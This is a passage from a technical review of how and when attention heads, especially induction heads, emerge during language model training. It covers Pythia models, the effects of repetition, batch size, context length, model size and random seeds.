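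*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a similar regularity in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first followed the overall frequency of single words and then the frequencies of longer and longer sequences. This held for two training datasets and for two types of network other than the transformer. The early stages of learning therefore do not depend on the details of one dataset, but this leaves open whether frequency determines when they occur.

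Some evidence also counts against the exact rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p(k). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls as training continues, which would mean that models learn rare skills sooner than the rule predicts. The paper offers an alternative "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another.

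### Taking away the reward for copying

Experiments that change the text provide stronger evidence than comparisons of learning order. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) changed which tokens a model learned to predict, while leaving the text unchanged. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, using Pythia's settings. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the same passage, the loss excluded the second token of the repeated pair. The model still read these tokens but was not trained to predict them, so induction heads would reduce the loss much less. The excluded tokens made up 31.7% of all tokens, which shows how often copying could help in this text.

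After 5,000 updates, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the altered model only 13.3%. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal in general did not cause the drop. The altered model also developed fewer and weaker induction heads, without the usual abrupt change in how well it used earlier text.

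Some copying remained, possibly because near-copies, such as the same word with and without a space in front, still helped predict the text. Copying fell further when Şahin and colleagues also left out pairs of similar tokens. Their main results, which come from one run of each kind, show that induction heads depend on text where copying helps prediction. They don't show that when the heads appear is proportional to how often copying helps.

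### How much repetition an induction head needs

Aoyama and colleagues varied the amount of repetition directly, using two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence

A B C D E F A B E F

the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. The second B is followed by something new, and nothing follows the final F. Two of the four repeats therefore reward copying, and the reliability is 0.5.

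The researchers generated text from the statistics of which words follow which in ordinary web pages, and adjusted it to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities, on passages of 64 tokens. Then they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head at the end of training. The models that formed induction heads were clearly separated from those that did not, and a fitted curve describes the boundary:

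reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The boundary marks where the fitted score is 0.5. At a frequency of 0.1, it is at a reliability of about 0.37. At a frequency of 0.01, it rises to about 0.89, so when few words repeat, the repeats have to be very reliable. Weaker heads can form below the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1, for example, the models formed induction heads at a reliability of 0.3.

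Reliability mattered more than frequency. Copying is correct for 9% of tokens both when frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9 and when those values are swapped, but induction heads formed only in the first case. At a reliability of 0.1, they didn't form at any frequency. The quantization model depends only on how often a skill helps, so it would predict the same result for the two 9% cases, but how often copying would give the wrong answer evidently matters too.

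The boundary does not carry over directly to real text. In 64-token passages from the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used elsewhere, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. According to the formula, induction heads would need a reliability of about 0.30 to form at that frequency, yet they formed in models trained on this text. One possible reason is that natural repetition is concentrated in certain words and passages, while the generated text spread it evenly. The Pile is far more repetitive than ordinary web text. In passages as long as Pythia's, with Llama 3's tokenizer, its frequency is 0.68 and its reliability is 0.48, compared with 0.52 and 0.15 for the web text.

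Aoyama and colleagues also built nine artificial languages to find out which other properties of text matter. The languages differed in whether each word affected the next, whether they had groups of words with similar uses, much like nouns or colours, and how much word frequency varied.

| Frequency and reliability | Languages that produced induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | none |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | only the one with word groups and a few very common words, as in natural language |
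| 0.9 and 0.9 | all those in which a word affects the next |

Repetition was therefore necessary, and other features of language mattered only near the boundary. The result is less certain for languages whose words do not affect one another, because heads in models trained on them scored low on prefix matching even with heavy repetition but showed copying on some other measures. All these experiments on generated text tested whether induction heads form and did not test when they form.

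### Tracing a head to its training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from heads in Pythia models and looking for the text that produced them. They studied induction heads and previous-token heads in four models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample z, they estimated

influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

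Here L(z) is the model's loss on the sample, and f measures how well the head works. For an induction head, f is how much the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the head's own weights, and H describes how the gradient of the loss changes as those weights change. The result estimates how much better the head would become if that sample counted slightly more in training.

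Such estimates can be wrong, so Chen and colleagues retrained the models to check them. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from updates 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. Ignoring these samples during training suppressed or delayed the head, while adding extra copies of them made it form sooner. The same changes with randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The influential samples were full of repeated structure, such as XML tags, mathematical notation, computer code, and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

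Repetition alone did not explain the effect. The researchers also added text that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens but was not selected by influence, and this text helped less than the selected samples.

Chen and colleagues used another language model to describe the patterns in samples that had influenced the smallest Pythia model, and then to write programs that generated new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16% in all four models. This result is the most relevant to the shared timing because the same text worked at different sizes. For the 160-million-parameter model, the text worked better than text based on that model's own influential samples.

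Other results fit the theory less well. The head kept growing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during part of its formation. If only the number of uses mattered, growth should have slowed to about a twentieth of its normal pace, unless the head was already close to its threshold. The timing also differed between model sizes. Chen and colleagues ended each formation window when the head's score reached about 0.4 to 0.5, which took about 2,000 updates in the model with 14 million parameters, 1,000 in the one with 70 million and 800 in the one with 160 million. These windows are approximate and follow one head per model, but they suggest that identical text does not produce identical timing, at least among very small models.

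### Does repetition change when a head begins to form?

Aoyama and colleagues themselves provide the main objection. In an experiment with natural text, they selected passages to control the share that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens, and kept batch size and context length fixed. They fitted three straight lines to the growth of the prefix-matching score and took the point where the first two met as the emergence point.

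More repetition made the heads grow faster once they had begun to form, with a correlation of 0.93 (p = 0.002). The correlation between repetition and when the heads began to form was −0.64 (p = 0.12). If repetition had no effect on when they began, a correlation at least this strong would still arise by chance about 12% of the time. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that repetition affects how steeply induction heads grow, and that the amount of text in each update determines when they start. If so, the frequency of a pattern in the training text cannot explain when the heads start to form.

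However, this is weak evidence that repetition has no effect. The reported correlations and p-values imply a sample of only seven models, for which even a correlation of −0.7 would not be significant. Models with more repetition also tended to start earlier, as the frequency explanation predicts. And the calculation leaves out the model trained on text where only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, because it formed no induction heads within its 1 billion tokens of training. If scarce repetition delays the heads, that may have been the most delayed model, and leaving it out would make the effect look smaller.

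The retraining experiments of Chen and colleagues are the best reply, because they changed the training text of real Pythia models, which made the heads form earlier or later. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also found that repetition made learning happen earlier in an artificial task where a model had to recall the second item of a pair. But Chen and colleagues describe the influential samples mainly as changing how fast a head develops. A head that starts at the usual time but grows faster will also reach any given score sooner, so their results do not show whether the samples also change when a head starts to develop.

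The two studies are compatible if the training text strongly affects when a head becomes useful but has less effect on when it begins to form. Frequency would then partly explain the shared timing, because the curves that Tigges and colleagues plotted reflect how heads grow as well as when they begin to form. It cannot fully explain the timing, since Aoyama and colleagues also found that heads begin to form at a different point when batch size or context length changes.

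### How often the other patterns occur

Nearly all of this evidence concerns induction heads. Extending the explanation to the other types of head would require knowing how often incrementing a number or suppressing a repeated word helps a model predict the text. Tigges, Michaud, Aoyama, Chen and their respective colleagues did not measure this. The group of number sequences that Michaud and colleagues found comes closest, but their sample contained only tokens that the model already predicted well, so the group's size doesn't show how common such sequences are in the Pile. Tigges and colleagues note that it is also unknown what name-mover heads do across ordinary text.

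The measurements in Gould et al. and McDougall et al. show what these heads do in a trained model, not how common the patterns are in the training text.

A rough calculation shows why the missing counts matter. Şahin and colleagues count 31.7% of the tokens in the Pile as ones that copying could help predict. Suppose that induction heads appear after 2 billion training tokens and successor heads by 8 billion. If learning time is proportional to 1/p(k), incrementing would have to help predict at least a quarter as many tokens as copying, or about 8% of the Pile. That seems far too many, even for text with many numbered lists and tables.

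A model can predict many repeated tokens without copying, so 31.7% overstates how often it needs an induction head. Successor heads also help with acronyms and copying, not just incrementing. Both facts reduce the gap. Some heads may also need fewer examples than others. But if each type of head can have its own threshold, the theory predicts only that each type will appear at the same point in models of different sizes, not that different types will appear together.

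The usefulness of copy suppression depends on what the model's earlier layers predict as well as on how often a pattern occurs in the training text, so frequency alone would not be enough to explain when copy suppression develops. In the Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin studied, the suppressing head developed after the copying heads. The timing of copy suppression may therefore depend less on how common a pattern is than on when the copying heads form.

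## The explanation from batch size and context length

The timing of induction heads depends on how a developer divides the training text into batches, even though this division does not change how often a pattern occurs in the text. When each update contains more text, the heads begin to form after fewer updates but more tokens. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models with the same batch size and context length, which may be why the heads appear at the same token count in models of different sizes.

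Most of the evidence comes from a study by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), first published as *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*. The study also includes experiments on repetition.

### Changing the amount of text in each update

Aoyama and colleagues trained two sets of two-layer models on 1 billion tokens of web text. In one set, they kept the context length at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch size from 4 to 512. In the other, they kept the batch size at 16 and varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. As in the repetition experiment, they dated a head's emergence by the first bend in the fitted lines, where its score is still low but starting to grow.

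Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads. More than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so copying would rarely have helped. The short context itself probably didn't prevent the heads from forming. In a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on artificial data with a context length of 4.

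To measure the effect of chance, Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the configurations with three seeds each. The table converts their averages, which they report as logarithms of the number of updates. The last column gives the predictions of a formula they fitted to a larger set of models.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates at emergence | Tokens at emergence | Tokens predicted by the formula |
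|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 407 million |

The standard deviation across seeds was 2% to 16%, far smaller than the differences between settings. At a context length of 1,024, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 cut the number of updates to a quarter but raised the number of tokens eightfold.

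This is a problem for the simplest version of the frequency explanation, in which a model learns a skill after using it a fixed number of times. The models with batch sizes of 16 and 512 trained on the same kind of text in passages of the same length, so copying helped equally often per token. Under this version, they should have developed the heads at the same token count, but they developed them at different token counts.

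### The timing formula

For the formula, Aoyama and colleagues used 35 models with about 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Fifteen were two-layer models and 14 were larger models of their own, with 125 or 350 million parameters. The other six were Pythia models. They tested batch size, context length and model size as predictors of the emergence point, and model size was the only one without a significant effect. Leaving it out gives

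N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

where N is the number of tokens at which induction heads begin to form, B is the batch size and C is the context length.

Both exponents would be 0 if the heads always began to form at a fixed token count, and 1 if they always began after a fixed number of updates, because N would then grow in proportion to the tokens in each update. The fitted values lie in between. Doubling the batch size raises the token count by about 55% and lowers the number of updates by about 23%. Doubling the context length raises the token count by about 30% and lowers the number of updates by about 35%.

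One reason for this pattern is that each update relies on an average over the whole batch. A larger batch makes that average less noisy and the update more useful, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows, so doubling the text in a batch makes each update less than twice as useful.

The correlation between the predicted and measured emergence points is 0.986. Those points span a wide range, so the correlation can be this high even when some individual predictions have sizeable errors. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048, for example, the heads needed almost 60% more tokens than the formula predicts. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models at a time, it explained 77 to 93% of the variation in the remaining fifth.

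The exponents are less certain than two decimal places imply. In the first version of the study, Aoyama and colleagues rounded both to 0.5. When they fitted the formula to only the six configurations in the table, they got exponents of about 0.53 for batch size and 0.41 for context length.

The fit also doesn't prove that model size has no effect. When size was included, the number of updates varied with size to the power −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. Over the 40-fold range from Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B, an effect within this interval could make the heads start up to 1.6 times sooner or later in the larger model. That limit is somewhat tighter than the twofold difference that could go undetected between Pythia's checkpoints, but larger models could still have a modest advantage, and there is some separate evidence that they do.

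### Two worked cases

Some sources disagree about Pythia's batch size. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, give it as 2,048, but the configuration published by Biderman and colleagues has 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each. With B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives

N ≈ 574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.8 billion tokens

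Each update processes 2,097,152 tokens, so this is about 390 updates.

For a small model with B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives

N ≈ 574,000 × 16^0.63 × 1,024^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9 ≈ 46 million tokens

The second model begins to form induction heads after about one eighteenth as many tokens as Pythia. Because each update processes only 16,384 tokens, this takes about 2,800 updates, seven times as many as Pythia needs.

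Induction heads therefore do not appear at a fixed number of tokens. Pythia models of different sizes develop them at similar points because they all use the same batch size and context length, and because model size itself has little effect. The formula accounts for the effect of batch size and context length. It also reflects the small effect of model size, but does not explain why a model with 40 times as many parameters should need about as much text.

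The data used to fit the formula included six Pythia models, so its estimate for Pythia is not an independent prediction. The fit to the six small configurations is a better check because it used no Pythia models. It predicts that induction heads start to form in Pythia at about 0.7 billion tokens, close to the full formula's estimate.

In a preliminary release of EleutherAI's Pythia, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches of about 4 million tokens, while the other sizes used 2 million. If the larger batches came from doubling B, the formula predicts that induction heads would begin to form at about 1.3 billion tokens in those three models and at 0.8 billion in the rest. The preliminary release can't test this prediction because it lacked checkpoints from the first 512 updates. EleutherAI added those checkpoints when it retrained the models, but the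 retrained models all used the same batch size.

### Why 0.8 billion and 2 billion tokens can both be right

Tigges and colleagues report that induction heads appear in Pythia soon after 2 billion tokens, more than twice the figure from the formula. The two figures describe different stages of the same process. Aoyama and colleagues date the point when the best head's score begins to rise, whereas the normalised curves of Tigges and colleagues become high only once the heads are well developed.

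The gaps between Pythia's checkpoints add to the difference. A head that begins to form at 0.8 billion tokens could still be weak at the 1.1 billion token checkpoint and strong at the next, at 2.1 billion. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that the formation window ended at about 2.1 billion tokens in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and at about 1.7 billion in the one with 160 million.

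A similar gap occurs in much smaller models. Aoyama and Wilcox date induction heads by the first checkpoint where the prefix-matching score exceeds a threshold. In a two-layer model with a batch size of 4 and a context length of 1,024, the score rose sharply at 64 million tokens, while the formula puts the start of growth at about 19 million. Comparing a threshold date for one model with the start of growth in another could therefore create a false two- or threefold difference in timing.

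### Longer contexts in a recall task

According to the formula, a longer context reduces the number of updates a model needs. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues found that it increases the number. In both studies, though, longer contexts require more tokens.

Their theory begins with a simple problem. A model receives C random vectors and has to calculate its answer from the last one alone. It must learn both which vector to attend to and what to do with it. At first its attention is uniform, so the relevant vector receives only 1/C of the weight, and the model learns slowly what to do with it. Once it has learned a little, attending to that vector begins to pay off. More attention then gives a clearer signal for learning the calculation, and this feedback produces a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop. The length of the plateau is approximately

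time on the plateau = ½ · C · √d · ln(ε · C · √d)

where d is the number of entries in each vector and ε is the fractional fall in the loss that marks the end of the plateau. Doubling the length of the sequence slightly more than doubles the time.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers on a recall task that requires an induction head. The model reads a list of pairs, such as "K 4, P 9, R 2", followed by "P", and has to answer "9". The training time needed to reach 5% accuracy was

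time = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs therefore made learning take nearly five times as long. The exponent of 2.25 is much larger than the simple theory predicts. Zucchet and colleagues suggest this is because an induction head needs two attention patterns, one in each layer, and the model has to learn them together.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads. It proposes that clusters of related items help because they shorten the distance the model has to search.

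Repetition can offset the delay. In the simple theory, showing the relevant vector r times divides the time on the plateau by roughly r. In the recall task, repeating the relevant item within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and using certain items more often across the training data made it up to twice as fast. Zucchet and colleagues measured both effects on test data without repetition. With too much repetition, the models could learn a shortcut, such as choosing the most frequent answer, that failed on the test data.

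Aoyama and colleagues reply that lengthening the context of ordinary text adds tokens to each update and repetitions to each passage, both of which make the heads develop earlier. It also makes the right token harder to find, which delays them. In the recall task, each sequence has only one answer to predict, whatever its length, so adding pairs mainly adds distractions, whereas in ordinary training a model learns from its prediction at every position.

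Aoyama and colleagues expect the first two effects to level off as contexts grow, so the third would eventually dominate. Their measurements support at least the levelling off. With a batch size of 16, each doubling of the context reduced the number of updates by about 42% between 64 and 256 tokens, about 31% between 256 and 1,024, and only 11% between 1,024 and 2,048. In another experiment, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads formed later at large context lengths. Aoyama and colleagues do not know whether the difficulty of finding the right token caused this, or whether it would happen with other settings.

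The reply is plausible, but it limits where the formula applies, because a single exponent for context length cannot describe an effect that weakens and then reverses. Pythia's context length of 2,048 is at the upper end of the range the formula is based on, so there is little basis for applying the formula to models that train on much longer passages.

### Learning rate and warm-up

Aoyama and colleagues varied batch size and context length but trained all their own models with the same peak learning rate, 0.0005. Each model also had a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually to its peak over the first 1% of training. Either setting could affect when the heads form. Developers often raise the learning rate for larger batches, which might change the exponent for batch size. Zucchet and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes,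 strongly affected the timing in their transformers.

Larger Pythia models were trained with lower learning rates, falling from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest, according to Biderman and colleagues. If larger models form heads sooner at a given learning rate, and lower learning rates delay the heads, the two effects could cancel out and make size look irrelevant. Aoyama and colleagues' own models avoid this problem, but the largest is only seven times the size of the smallest.

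Warm-up could also matter, because the two groups of models may have been at different stages of it when the heads began to form. In the small models, a warm-up over 1% of training ends at 10 million tokens, before the heads began to form in any of the six configurations in the table. In Pythia, a warm-up of the same proportion would last 1,430 updates, so heads that began to form at update 390 would do so while the learning rate was about a quarter of its peak. If the warm-up had the same length in every Pythia model, it would be another shared setting that could help align their timing.

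The models also differed in their training text. The Pythia models had the largest batch size in the data, and they trained on the Pile, which is more repetitive than the web text used for the other models. If repetitive text makes heads begin to form sooner, the formula would understate how much a larger batch raises the token count. Training models of several sizes on the same text, while varying the batch size, learning rate and warm-up separately, would show how much each contributes.

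### Batch size and heads that follow grammar

Batch size also affects when at least one other kind of structure develops. Aoyama and Wilcox studied heads whose attention follows grammatical relations, such as the one between an object and its verb, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. For each type of relation, they found the head that best matched it, then calculated the share of words for which that head attended most strongly to the correct grammatical partner.

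Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with several batch sizes and compared them with three Pythia models. Induction heads and syntactic attention structure both emerged at different points depending on the batch size. In a two-layer model with a batch size of 4, the grammatical score rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. In Pythia it rose at about 0.5 billion tokens, before induction heads became strong. They concluded that the number of tokens alone does not determine the timing, but they did not fit a formula for it.

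Aoyama and Wilcox mainly studied how well language models predict the time people take to read each word. Oh and Schuler had found that Pythia models of every size predicted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens and then got worse. When Aoyama and Wilcox included models with other batch sizes, this peak moved together with the emergence of the heads in three of the four sets of reading data. This token count, too, changed with the training settings, although it had looked like a general fact about how much text a model needs.

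### Extending the formula to other heads

Nobody has fitted the formula to successor, copy-suppression or name-mover heads. If the effect of batch size comes from less noisy updates, it should apply to anything a model learns, and the results for grammatical structure are consistent with that. The size of the effect could still vary between types of head.

The effect of batch size and context length differs even between measures of copying. When Aoyama and colleagues dated the rise in accuracy on a recall task instead of the rise in prefix-matching scores, model size again had no significant effect, but the exponents in the token formula fell to about 0.41 for batch size and 0.20 for context length. With these exponents, the formula puts the rise in recall accuracy at about 0.9 billion tokens for Pythia's settings, close to the figure for the heads, but at about 150 million tokens for a batch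 size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, three times the figure for the heads.

The same could be true of the different heads that Tigges and colleagues followed. For example, context length may matter less for successor heads than for induction heads. A longer passage gives an induction head more earlier text to copy from, but when a successor head continues a numbered list, the previous number is often only a few lines back.

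If name-mover heads followed the same exponents as induction heads, training Pythia with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024 would move their window from 2–8 billion tokens to roughly 0.1–0.4 billion. Researchers could test this by using several batch sizes to train models large enough to learn the IOI task, and scoring the heads at frequent checkpoints. Until then, shared settings are only a conjectured explanation for the timing of any heads other than induction heads.

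## The case that larger models learn sooner and that chance matters

The timing formula has no term for model size. Its main evidence comes from scores that measure what attention heads do, rather than whether a model completes a given text correctly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead measured when models learned to do tasks, and found that larger Pythia models learned several simple ones earlier on average than smaller models. Chance also mattered, because two models of the same size could learn the same task at very different points in training.

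### Fifty training runs

The study covered Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) had added nine runs with new random seeds to the original run at each size. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and how the training documents were shuffled and cut into passages. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the initial weights, but these runs cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of different batches.

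There were four tasks, each with a single main prompt:

| Task | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string of numbers from "1" to "9", then the same string up to "8" | "9" |
| In-context repetition | A text that already contains "atten" followed by "tion", and ends in "atten" | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next entry |
| IOI | The sentence about John and Mary | "Mary" |

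A model counted as having learned a task once the correct token was its most likely prediction. In symbols, the emergence point is

t* = the smallest t for which argmax p_t(y | x) = y*

where x is the prompt, y* is the correct token and p_t(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to token y at update t. Since the checkpoints are some distance apart, Baherwani and colleagues took the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

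On all four tasks, larger models learned more often and earlier on average. With 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned the copying task, but some of the smaller models had not learned it after 300 billion tokens. Even small models learned in-context repetition early, while most runs at about the size of GPT-2 small did not learn IOI. If the averages include only the runs that succeeded, they understate the advantage of size because they leave out the slowest small models.

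The abilities also appeared abruptly. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, reports that in one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct number in the copying task stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Probability is continuous, so the pass-or-fail definition did not create this jump. But "abrupt" is relative to the whole of training, because the checkpoints after the first 1,000 updates are 2.1 billion tokens apart, about as much text as a Pythia model processes before its induction heads appear.

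Ten successes out of ten are also weaker evidence of reliability than they may seem, because a true failure rate of 26% would still produce them about one time in twenty. When Baherwani and colleagues tried other strings, only seven of the ten largest models copied all of them correctly.

### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what changed when an ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that completed the prompt correctly with the one before it:

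1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded where each head attended.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but gave one head the attention weights from the later checkpoint.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and repeated the test for every head.
4. They selected the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced the attention weights of all 16 at once.

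Replacing only the attention weights of the 16 heads recovered most of the gain in probability, with everything else, including the OV circuits and MLP layers, kept from the earlier checkpoint. In the copying example, two heads spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier checkpoint. In the later one, the first attended to the preceding token and the second to the token it had to copy. Replacing the attention weights of those two heads alone recovered most of the gain. In the IOI example, a head at the final "to" put much of its attention on "John" in the earlier checkpoint and most of it on "Mary" in the later one.

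This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoints failed because their heads attended to the wrong places. The rest of the model could already use the information once the right heads delivered it. The test is less specific in small models, because sixteen heads are 4% of the 384 in Pythia-410M but a third of the 48 in Pythia-70M. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so these heads might not help as much with other prompts.

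### Why an attention pattern can take a long time to find

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks that do have one. In the linear-map task, the model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three relevant bits differ from one output to the next but stay the same throughout training. In symbols,

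output = A · input (mod 2)

where A is a 16-by-16 grid of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. The ones in a row mark the input bits that matter for that output, so A is also the attention pattern that the model has to learn.

A one-layer model with eight heads learned this task in jumps. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then fell sharply as the model learned a single output bit. In one jump that the researchers examined, two heads switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct input bits. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

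When the researchers raised the heads' attention scores at the correct positions, the long flat periods disappeared, so the arithmetic was not the difficult part. In a harder version, in which each output depended on eight bits, a model with raised scores learned the task in under 1,000 updates, while an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000.

The delay may be partly due to the number of possible patterns for a head. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. The tasks were hardest when about half the bits mattered, which is also when the number of combinations is highest.

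The number of combinations can't be the whole explanation. 32 input bits have only 496 possible pairs, fewer than the 560 possible sets of three among 16 bits. Yet with 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing within 10,000 updates unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. *The emergence of sparse attention* explains that longer sequences also give the model a weaker signal about where to attend.

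A second artificial task varied the length of the input but kept the number of relevant tokens fixed. The colour of each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model still took longer to start improving when the rows were longer, and with 512 cells it did not improve at all in 10,000 updates. When the researchers raised the attention scores at the correct positions, the model started improving after about 100 updates regardless of length.

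In both tasks, where a head should attend depends only on position. An induction head has to find a matching token that could be anywhere, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that such heads may develop differently.

### Why more heads could help

The number of heads might explain why larger Pythia models learned sooner. Longer sequences cannot be the reason, because Pythia models of every size have the same context length. In both artificial tasks, adding heads lowered the final loss. Many small heads also did better than a few large ones of the same total width, although very small heads slowed learning in the task with coloured cells.

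Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one. If each of H heads has a probability q of finding the pattern within a given stretch of training, then

P(at least one head finds it) = 1 − (1 − q)^H

With q = 1%, the chance is 38% for a model with 48 heads, like Pythia-70M, and 98% for one with 384 heads, like Pythia-410M. This would explain both why larger models learn sooner and why small models of the same size differ so much.

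However, the calculation predicts too large an effect for induction heads. When q is small, the average wait for the first success is roughly proportional to 1/H. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, 21 times as many as Pythia-70M, so its first induction head should appear about 21 times sooner. But Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appeared during a similar period of training in both models. The heads' chances of success may not be independent, since they all train on the same text and receive similar signals from it. Or chance may matter less for patterns that are useful very often.

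More parameters do not always help. On the linear-map task, extra layers made no difference or made learning much worse, and models with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it within 10,000 updates.

### Skills that some runs never learn

With ten runs per size, Baherwani and colleagues could only roughly estimate how often a model succeeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used 200 seeds at each size. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly could not.

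As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success when that share passed one half. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the ability requires the larger size.

One-layer models never succeeded, however wide they were, so there was a real minimum size. But some models succeeded at sizes well below the point where most did. Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so a strict pass mark did not create them.

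Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers randomised only the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, then continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, some models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25%, about what guessing would achieve. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. Much of the success therefore consisted of learning to answer in the right format.

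Larger models sometimes varied more than smaller ones. In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements into questions using a rule based on sentence structure rather than word order. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

Zhao and colleagues measured whether models had a skill at the end of training, not when they acquired it. These are related because a run that would have learned a task after 400 billion tokens counts as a failure if training stops at 300 billion. But their seeds split into separate groups on tests that differed from most of the training data, while the language models' ordinary training loss varied smoothly across seeds. Induction heads reduce the ordinary loss directly and by a large amount, so chance may affect their timing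 less than it affected the skills in this study.

### Heads that appear on time in every run

Trott used the same Pythia runs to study heads that attend to the preceding token and found that chance had little effect on their timing. The average correlation between the attention curves of two runs was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The curves also rose after about the same number of updates, which matters because curves that rise once and then level off can correlate highly even when they rise at different times.

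Chance had more influence on where the heads formed. In the 14-million-parameter models, they developed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott concludes that the heads appear at a consistent time in training, but not in a consistent location.

Size did have a small effect on timing. Trott's estimate for how the onset changes with the logarithm of model size is −0.18, with a standard error of 0.05. If he measured the onset as a logarithm to the same base, then

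updates at onset ∝ N^(−0.18)

where N is the number of parameters. The heads would then start to form about 1.8 times sooner at 410 million parameters than at 14 million. Between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the same rule gives a factor of 1.9. In the curves that Tigges and colleagues published, a difference of that size could be hidden in the gap between two checkpoints. Trott's margin of error also overlaps with the range of size effects that Aoyama and colleagues could not rule out. On this reading, the three studies agree that size has at most a weak effect on when these heads start to form.

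Van der Wal and colleagues found similar consistency in the models' general abilities. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to improve at around 1,000 updates across sizes and seeds. Runs of the same size usually ended with similar accuracy, apart from two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss rose sharply during training.

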